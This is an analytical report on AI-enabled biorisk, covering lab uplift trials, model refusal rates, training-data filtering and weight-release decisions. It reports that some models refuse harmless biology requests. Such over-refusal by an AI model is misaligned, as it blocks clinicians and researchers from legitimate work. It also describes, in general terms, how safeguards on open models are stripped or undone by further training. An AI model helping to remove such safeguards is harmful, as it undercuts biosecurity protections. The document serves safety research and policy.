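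AI gave no advantage on a long virology task for which every participant received the key research paper. Participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the hardest part of the task, finding the right source. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from faster searching.

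Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely sure of an answer, they were correct about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. A confident mistake on a test loses one question, but in a laboratory it can waste days of work, and the person may not find out which step went wrong.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI and the web and 76 to work with the web alone.

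Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks.

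Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the web group (6.6%) completed all three.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the web group succeeded. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets stuck early in a task also misses all its later steps, so a small early lead can persist through the rest of the task.

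After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes 1, which would mean no effect. The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5% under the model. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

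### What so few completions can show

Because about 6% of each group completed all three core tasks, chance strongly influenced the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the probability of completing all three is the product of the probabilities for each one. Someone with a 40% chance on each task, for example, has only a 6.4% chance of completing all three. One or two lucky participants could therefore change which group had the higher rate. With two more completions, the AI group's rate would have been 7.8%, above the web group's 6.6%.

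Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions, assuming that 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed were more cautious but still predicted 12% and 27%.

At the observed completion rates, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

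Both forecasts implied that AI would make completion a little more than twice as likely. The trial did not rule this out, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, although the pooled model's best estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32. The trial did give strong evidence against the forecast completion rates of 27% and 40% for novices with AI, who completed the core tasks far less often.

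The low success rate may matter more than the ratio for judging danger, because a very small chance is still small if AI doubles it. One of the trial's organisers writes that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the result, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory (METR, 2026).

The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or connect the separate tasks into one project, so their success rates overstate what novices could do on their own. But the rates may also understate what a more determined novice could do, because participants worked only four hours a day for eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home. Such a person could take longer and learn to use the models better. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph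 of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem.

### How the advice went wrong

The low completion rate may mean that written advice can't replace practice at the bench. The participants' views fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model, and the AI users' confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA task, the AI group first requested materials sooner than the web group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

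*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find where people in the AI group had failed at the DNA task. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of those 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 33 people had chosen the right materials, and 29 of them had also chosen the right method.

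Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however skilled they were. The other 17 had a workable plan and still failed, so manual skill mattered too. Together with the 12 people who succeeded, they make 29 people with a workable plan, a success rate of 41%. That rate may be too high an estimate for the whole group, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench.

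Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect. But better answers to old questions don't show that people would do better work, and users of newer models may fail at a later step instead.

### How much hands-on skill matters

Sceptics argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills and judgment people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to an apprenticeship in plumbing or surgery. A student can need more than 50 attempts to learn even to move small amounts of liquid accurately. On this view, AI makes instructions easier to find, but the hard part is learning to carry them out.

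Scientists at SecureBio reply that this argument treats very different skills as one barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one. Learning to run a documented procedure and recognise its common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

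The trial gives some support to each side. More than half of the web group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. The result fits the estimates of Jia and colleagues, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, even with a stocked laboratory and about 150 hours of work.

Expert judgment is the kind of tacit knowledge that AI seems most likely to supply, since people can put at least some of it into words. VCT tests this judgment by asking why an experiment failed, which is why Epoch AI considered it much more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. The leading models of 2026 score well above o3 on VCT, and o3 was among the strongest models that participants in both 2026 studies could use. But VCT, like any written test, doesn't measure whether someone has the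 manual skill to carry out a model's advice.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes a separate argument about the number of steps. If a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is about 0.8% (0.5⁷). Help with a few steps makes little difference, since raising two of them to 70% brings the overall chance to only about 1.5%.

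This argument assumes that AI leaves most steps as hard as before. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 70%, close to the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to about 8%. The calculation also allows only one try at each step. With two independent tries at each, the overall chance would be 13% even without AI. Real projects are less simple, but in this calculation a modest benefit on every step matters far more than a large benefit on one.

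Materials and facilities are another obstacle. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials, and DNA suppliers' screening of orders makes some materials harder to get. Epoch notes that a virology laboratory is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention, but that many people already have access to one. AI can't replace equipment, although it might help someone plan how to obtain it. The laboratory trial did not include this stage.

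Intent is probably the hardest barrier to study. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Most people who could attempt one don't want to. The article also quotes Dario Amodei's opposite concern, that AI could give the ability to people who already have the motive. Uplift trials can't settle this disagreement because they measure what volunteers can do, not how many people want to do harm.

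### From the models of 2025 to open models

The two studies used closed models, but their results are now relevant to models that anyone can download. CAISI rates DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, and most of the models in the two studies were older than GPT-5. So by mid-2026, people could probably download models at least as capable overall as those the novices had used.

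If this inference is right, V4 Pro should give a novice a large benefit on computer tasks and at best a modest one in the laboratory. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, as a downloaded model does unless the user adds them, which makes the comparison somewhat closer.

The inference could be wrong because CAISI's ratings combine several fields, and V4 Pro may be weaker in biology than GPT-5. Image reading could also matter, since 60% of the AI group in the laboratory trial uploaded images. A model that reads images badly would have been less useful to those participants, even if its text answers were just as good.

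The trial is a weaker guide to newer open models. GLM-5.2 matches a closed model released almost four months after the trial ended, and Kimi K3 is stronger than GLM-5.2, at least in computer security. The low completion rates in 2025 therefore can't show that these models would be equally unhelpful in the lab. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because people can build better tools around a model after its release.

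### Small models and expert users

No published trial appears to have tested whether a model that runs on a personal computer improves people's laboratory work. Epoch found that such models trailed closed ones by 6 to 12 months on general tests, so they should have matched the closed models of mid-2025 by mid-2026. Catching up in biology may take longer, because small models gain rare factual knowledge slowly.

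Even a small model with the same VCT score as o3 might help a novice less. Experts write benchmark questions with the right terms and relevant details, whereas novices often leave out what matters. Rodriguez and colleagues found that weak prompts caused more trouble for the mid-2025 models than for the 2026 models, and small models could have a similar weakness. Small models are also less reliable over many steps, and a laboratory project involves a long series of connected decisions. A trial could measure the difference by giving a third group a small open-weight model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of such a trial's costs are fixed, and METR says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

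The other large gap concerns users who already know some biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed AI's effect on how well participants grew cells. This is weak evidence about experts, since nearly everyone in the trial was close to a beginner.

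One small comparison suggests that large open-weight models are already useful to specialists. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked several models to research a harmless laboratory technique and graded their reports. Kimi K3 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro each received 85% at their highest effort setting. Claude Opus 5 received 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question graded by one person can't establish which model is best, but the comparison does show how a closed model's refusals can make an open one more useful for legitimate research. Both open models are still far too large to run on a personal computer.

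METR's article calls for trials with experts but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success in new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and dual-use work needs closer oversight. For novices, the article proposes a new laboratory trial about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests for each model released in between. If a trial found a problem, the developer of a closed model could tighten its safeguards. The article acknowledges that this plan would not work for irreversible releases, including every open-weight model.

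## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

A developer can put safeguards around a model, in its behaviour or in its knowledge. Safeguards around the model include account monitoring and classifiers that screen questions and answers. Safeguards in its behaviour come from training it to refuse hazardous requests. Data filtering limits its knowledge by leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

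Some developers publish classifiers along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can easily switch them off. Refusals and gaps in knowledge are part of the weights, so every downloaded copy starts out with them.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Around the model | Absent unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
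| Account monitoring and bans | Around the model | Absent |
| Trained refusals | In its behaviour | Present at first, but users can remove them |
| Data filtering | In its knowledge | Present until someone supplies the missing knowledge |

### How often open models refuse

Trained refusals affect everyone who uses a downloaded model without modifying it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, tested these refusals in 52 models from ten developers, using 542 prompts written by fifteen experts with doctorates. In 398 of the prompts, the user asks for hazardous or dual-use information that a model should not give the general public. The other 144 concern harmless biology that a model should always explain.

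Each model received each prompt ten times, and a jury of three language models usually judged whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. Replies that gave the information with a warning counted as answers, while those that offered only general or related information counted as refusals.

| Model | Access | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | 76.3% |
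| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.4% | About 98% or more |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 47.1% | About 98% or more |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | 37.1% | About 98% or more |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

The open-weight model with the highest refusal rate, gpt-oss-120b, refused under half of the hazardous prompts. Some closed models refused fewer. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the developer with the highest scores, refused 41.1%. Closed access lets a developer block hazardous requests but does not guarantee that the developer will.

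BioTIER doesn't check whether the answers are correct. A weak model that answers everything may be wrong most of the time, so a low refusal rate matters more in a capable model such as GLM-5.2 than in an old or very small one.

DeepSeek V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts in most of its attempts. Adding the answers of five more models raised the total only to 388. One permissive model therefore provides nearly as much as a group of them, and stricter refusals in the other models make little difference to someone willing to switch. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available. Safeguards on closed models still matter, however, for abilities that open models do not yet have.

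Beam, a newer open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from the American company Reflection AI, refused 64.6% of the hazardous BioTIER prompts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It came second among the 13 open models in that comparison. Reflection ran the test itself, so a difference of a few points from SecureBio's scores would mean little, but Beam scored 17.5 points higher than the 47.1% SecureBio measured for gpt-oss-120b.

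In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more readily than the American models but less readily than the other Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as a person hosting it would, and left the American models' public filters on. The comparison therefore shows what a user of each model would get, but not how much of the difference comes from the filters rather than the models' training.

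CAISI also tried publicly known prompts designed to get around refusals, and these often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompting. RAND researchers who tested several open-weight models reported in October 2026 that removing the models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

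Developers of closed models can also change their safeguards after release. When Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models in July 2026, only weeks after the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. Filters in Google's service accounted for none of its refusals in the first test and almost all of them in the second. Such an update would not have affected copies of an open-weight model. Refusal rates can also fall. GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and that of xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%.

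### The cost of refusing too much

Refusals also block legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused about 34 of the 144 harmless BioTIER prompts. SecureBio warns that over-refusal can hinder clinicians, students, teachers and researchers. In the molecular biologist's comparison described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a harmless research task that two open models did well.

A working biologist would probably meet fewer refusals than the BioTIER score would imply, because ten of the 24 themes in the harmless set were deliberately chosen to be close to hazardous topics, and the strictest models made most of their mistakes in those themes. A model can also refuse more hazardous prompts without refusing many more harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for hazardous prompts rose by 28 points, while its rate of answering harmless ones changed by no more than about two.

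Developers of open models face the same trade-off. One stage of reinforcement learning in Beam's safety training raised the model's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but lowered its answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage reversed most of the drop in answers to harmless requests, but also about half of the rise in refusals of harmful ones. These figures cover all kinds of harm, not just biology.

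Size may affect how well a model can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. In an early version of Beam's safety training, Reflection increased the model's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the training data the same. Wrongful refusals fell by nearly half, although the model also handled harmful requests slightly less well. If this pattern extends to models small enough for personal computers, they would refuse more legitimate requests, giving users with such requests more reason to remove the refusal training.

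Some information is too risky for the general public but necessary for certain researchers. Marshall and colleagues put 149 of the 398 hazardous prompts in this group and recommend that verified scientists get answers to them. RAND also favours managed access, in which a provider checks who the user is. The developer of a closed model can do this, but open-weight models include no reliable way to check who is asking, so their trained refusals must apply equally to vaccine researchers and anonymous strangers.

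### Leaving hazardous material out of training

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of data filtering on language models. For it, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, a size that fits easily on a personal computer.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms associated with hazardous biology and let through those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small language model could then classify each remaining document as being about a hazardous topic or as ordinary biology with similar vocabulary. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

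The researchers tried a strict and a looser version of the filter. Both removed every document that the first stage had flagged in the main training text, or 8.4% of the total. In a final phase of training on more specialised text, the strict version again removed every flagged document, 9.4% of the total, while the looser one removed only the 5.0% that the second stage confirmed. The second stage classified nearly half of the flagged documents in that phase as harmless, so a strict filter discards a lot of ordinary science along with the hazardous material.

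To measure the filter's effect, the researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model of the same design, trained on the same amount of text (550 billion tokens). To make up for the text the filter had removed, they trained the filtered models on a little of the remaining text more than once. Because the training data was the only deliberate difference, the filter is the likely cause of any large gap in scores.

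The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the 868 WMDP biology questions that had passed their check for guessable answers. They also used 1,076 questions in a harder format, in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side and so can't find the right one by elimination. The filtered models scored lower than their unfiltered twin in both formats, and no better than chance in the harder one. They showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

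These models were weak by the standards of 2025, however. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered twin passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, while Qwen2.5 7B, a model of almost the same size, scores 75%. Developers now train on far more text. Beam, for example, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as these models. If a filter misses the same share of hazardous documents in a collection that large, about 43 times as many will remain in the training data, perhaps enough for the model to learn the facts they contain. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering.

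### Resistance to later training

Anyone who has the weights can train a model further, so a useful safeguard has to withstand some of that training. *Deep Ignorance* filtered material out of its models' training data, then trained the models on related biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this further training as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Those safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

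The likely reason is that training a model to refuse or suppress a topic leaves most of its knowledge of the topic in place, and further training can make that knowledge accessible again. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the material for the first time.

Companies and hospitals often train an open model further on their own documents, which could unintentionally weaken a safeguard added after the original training. When the researchers trained their models on unrelated encyclopedia text, that kind of safeguard quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase.

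The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the number the models processed in their original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for such retraining would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

Collecting the data may be the larger obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* cites a cost of more than $200,000 to create the WMDP datasets and questions, which contain only harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. According to the paper, a truly hazardous collection would probably be harder to assemble because it would require expertise, and nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model would learn from it. Filtering therefore probably offers more protection against novices, who can't tell which material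 is missing, than against specialists, who could select it themselves.

### When filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the abstract came with the question. Web search can supply missing material in the same way. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a person who can find a document through search could also read it without the model, which limits the uplift. But a model can explain a difficult paper to someone who would not have understood it alone, so there may still be some uplift.

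As a second safeguard, the researchers trained some of the filtered models to disrupt their own processing of hazardous topics. These models no longer answered well even when given the abstract. No combination of safeguards withstood every method the researchers tried.

How much data a developer removes also seems to matter. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, with little apparent effect on the model's biology scores. *Deep Ignorance* used filters meant to remove the whole topic, and biology scores fell.

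Filtering is also better at removing knowledge than at changing how a model behaves. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers an entire scientific field. The evidence is much weaker for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. A model needs specific facts to give accurate technical help, but not to write abusive text.

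### Specialised biological models

Developers of specialised biological models also filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Wei and colleagues found that filtering the training data was not enough on its own. In some cases further training quickly restored abilities that the filter should have prevented, and the model had retained some relevant information despite the filter. They had no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so they could not measure how much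 the filter had achieved.

Maiwald and colleagues made the comparison that had been missing for protein models by training versions on filtered and unfiltered data at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on other proteins.

The effect of filtering grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models improved considerably at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), although they improved 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering has little effect on a very small model because such a model would have learned little about viruses anyway.

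Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance at every size, for under $80 of computing time even at 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance.

Filtering probably protects these models less than it protects language models because the missing data is easier to obtain. Scientists deposit sequences in public databases, in a format that a model can learn from directly, while practical laboratory knowledge is scattered across papers and specialists' memories. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models, or to the most sensitive data, may also be necessary.

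### Attempts to build stronger resistance

Researchers have tried for several years to build tamper-resistant models, which would keep their safeguards through further training. Casper and colleagues say that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a realistic goal is to make this expensive. Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, doubts that tamper-resistant safeguards are achievable and adds that closed models can also be tampered with.

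One possible safeguard is to teach the model false information about hazardous topics. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by having a language model rewrite papers on those topics with errors, then adding the altered papers to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often left the models scoring higher on the hazardous questions. The paper suggests that the false papers may still have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well on multiple-choice tests.

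In *DETER*, a more recent paper, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical papers as a filtered-only model before it could predict them as well as an unfiltered one. Suppressing medical text more strongly also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, though this trade-off improved in larger models. Medical papers were a substitute for hazardous material, and nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for virology in a model of useful size.

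Other researchers train a model to concentrate its knowledge of a hazardous topic in a small group of parameters, which the developer can delete before release. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the advantage over filtering is that one training run produces two models. The developer could publish the reduced version and offer the full one to verified scientists through a closed service. This would give those scientists access that neither filtering nor trained refusals can provide in an open model.

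### What filtering could do about spread

Of the safeguards in the table above, only filtering the training data reduces the knowledge stored in a small model. If a specialist fact was never in that data, the user has to find it elsewhere.

Small models already store few rare facts, so filtering the training data may remove less knowledge from them than from large ones. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies, of language models with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters, in which filtering had larger effects on larger models. But small models are worse at making up for missing knowledge, because they are unreliable at long searches across several sources. A filtered small model may therefore be less useful for hazardous work than its answers to questions about a single supplied document suggest.

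The effects of data filtering can also carry over from one model to the next. Many small models start from another developer's weights, as DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the original developer had filtered its training data, models built on those weights would begin with the same gaps in knowledge. Distillation could fill those gaps if the larger teacher model had unfiltered training data and its outputs covered the missing topics. To prevent this, the developer of the small model would have to filter those outputs as well.

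Filtering doesn't help much if even one developer in a size tier skips it, because people can choose any model that fits their hardware. The BioTIER results show how much a single permissive model can provide. Unfiltered models that are already public also remain available after developers start filtering later ones. Small models had reached WMDP's level of biology knowledge by 2025, so filtering can't remove that knowledge from personal computers. It could still slow the arrival of the rarer expertise that WCB and VCT measure.

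### Who filters

Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, and cite Llama 3 and Gemma 3 as examples. *Deep Ignorance* found in 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed or how they checked the result.

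| Model | Size tier | What the developer has said about filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Personal computer | Filters harmful content, without precise details |
| gpt-oss | Personal computer and single server | Roughly halved several biology datasets |
| Beam | Single server | Removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content |
| Evo 2 | Personal computer | Left out viruses that infect complex organisms |
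| ESM3-open | Personal computer | Left out a large set of viral proteins |

A developer's claim that it filters its training data is too vague to rely on. For example, Reflection lists data filtering among its safety measures, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes no filter for hazardous biology. Reflection says future filtering will target individual harms.

Neither Maiwald et al. nor *Deep Ignorance* names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai among the developers that filter. These companies may filter without disclosing it. The question matters because their models include most of the strongest open-weight ones and the starting points for many small ones. Outsiders could look for signs of filtering by comparing a model's scores on hazardous biology with its scores in neighbouring subjects, since an effective filter should leave an unusually large gap. They can't settle the question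 by training an unfiltered version of the model, because they don't have the original data.

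## Comparing models by tier before a release decision

Users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, and data filtering gives only partial protection, so the decision whether to publish the weights is a developer's most important safeguard. The developer needs to know how capable the model is in biology and how much it adds to what people can already download. How much it adds depends on which existing models the developer compares it with, because a model that is no more capable than the best open models may still add a lot for people who can only run models on a personal computer.

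### Marginal risk and absolute thresholds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. If people can already download a model that is good at troubleshooting virology experiments, releasing an equally good model that runs on the same hardware adds little risk, even if the ability is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues, who studied gpt-oss before OpenAI released it, call the same idea differential harm. They gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model once it is public.

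Nobody can measure marginal risk directly, so developers measure a difference in test scores instead:

marginal capability = candidate's score − best score among the reference models

The candidate is the model the developer may release, and the reference models are those that people already have. To estimate the risk from the difference in their test scores, the developer would need to know how many more people could use the candidate, what they could achieve with it in a laboratory, and how many of them want to do harm. But if the candidate scores no higher than the reference models on any relevant test, and the same people can already use the reference models, the release probably adds little risk.

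An absolute threshold is a level of capability at which a developer withholds a model or adds safeguards, regardless of what other models are available. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a level called High, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices enough additional help to create a known biological threat.

Absolute and marginal risk tests can lead to opposite decisions. A model might be far ahead of every other open model and still too weak to be dangerous, so it would pass the absolute test and fail the marginal one. The harder case is a dangerous model that is no better than those already public. A developer who considers only marginal risk would release it, but one with an absolute threshold would not.

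### Running the comparison

The developer first needs to choose at least three reference models: the open-weight model with the best biology scores, the best open-weight model that runs on the same hardware as the candidate, and a closed model whose risk the developer has already assessed. Scores from human experts and from people with only web search are also useful, because marginal risk is also measured against sources other than AI. A cut-off date, such as two weeks before the decision, prevents the developer from leaving out inconvenient models.

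All the models then need equal elicitation, which means the same questions, tools, number of attempts, grader and effort to bring out their abilities. Web search alone can change the result. On WCB, the test of rare expert knowledge, DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 26.7% without search, according to an online summary of Wallace and colleagues. Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that appears to use R1, scored 43.1%. The version of gpt-oss-120b that was strongest at biology scored 47.9% with search, which is 21 points higher than R1-0528 without search but only 5 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research.

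Equal elicitation is expensive if it includes further training. Casper and colleagues point out that computing costs make such tests difficult to run across the thousands of open models, and that evaluators lack the infrastructure to do so. A developer can reduce the work by testing only the two or three strongest models in each size tier.

The developer should also assume that users will remove the refusals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or motive to do so, but the highly motivated few are a concern. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it always refused, while a version without refusals scored 62.5%.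 The 0% score therefore does not measure what the model knows. Gaps in knowledge left by data filtering last longer than refusals, so the developer can give them some weight after testing how easily further training fills them.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about the difference between two models. If the models answer separate sets of *n* questions and their scores, as fractions, are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is:

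SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If two models score 48% and 45% on 100 questions each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −11 to +17. Measuring the difference to within 3 points either way would take about 2,100 questions per model, and the version of WCB in the gpt-oss study had only 70. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question usually reduces the error, but a developer should still publish the interval along with the difference.

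Finally, the developer applies a rule that it fixed before seeing the results, because a company that has just spent millions on a model has an incentive to emphasise whichever tests favour release. For example, the developer might commit to withholding the weights if, on two of four named tests, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the candidate's lead over the best reference model is more than 10 points. Using the upper end makes an imprecise test count against release, which gives the developer a reason to run larger tests.

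Outsiders can check whether a developer followed its rule only if they knew the rule beforehand. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation. NTIA recommended that the US government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available, and that the results be public as far as possible.

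### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

OpenAI followed much of this procedure before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It investigated whether a skilled attacker could raise the larger model to High, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance the biology capabilities of open models. To answer both questions, OpenAI made a worst-case version of gpt-oss-120b, which it did not release, that did not refuse requests and was as strong in biology as its researchers could make it. They assumed an attacker with expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars.

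The closed reference model was o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The researchers used a version that did not refuse, to represent what a persistent user might get out of a closed model. The open reference models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

OpenAI's four main biology tests for this comparison were a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the long written questions about biological threats, and two tests of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Of the troubleshooting tests, ProtocolQA uses published protocols, and TroubleshootingBench uses 52 protocols that experts had carried out themselves and that are not available online. The paper presents most scores in charts, and the figures below come from the online summary of Wallace and colleagues.

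| Test | gpt-oss-120b, worst case | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 75.7% | 76.9% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 67.8% |
| Long written questions | 71.5% | 72.0% | 74.4% | 66.6% | 76.8% |
| ProtocolQA | 28.2% | 39.2% | 23.8% | 15.4% | 22.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 18.3% | 16.7% |

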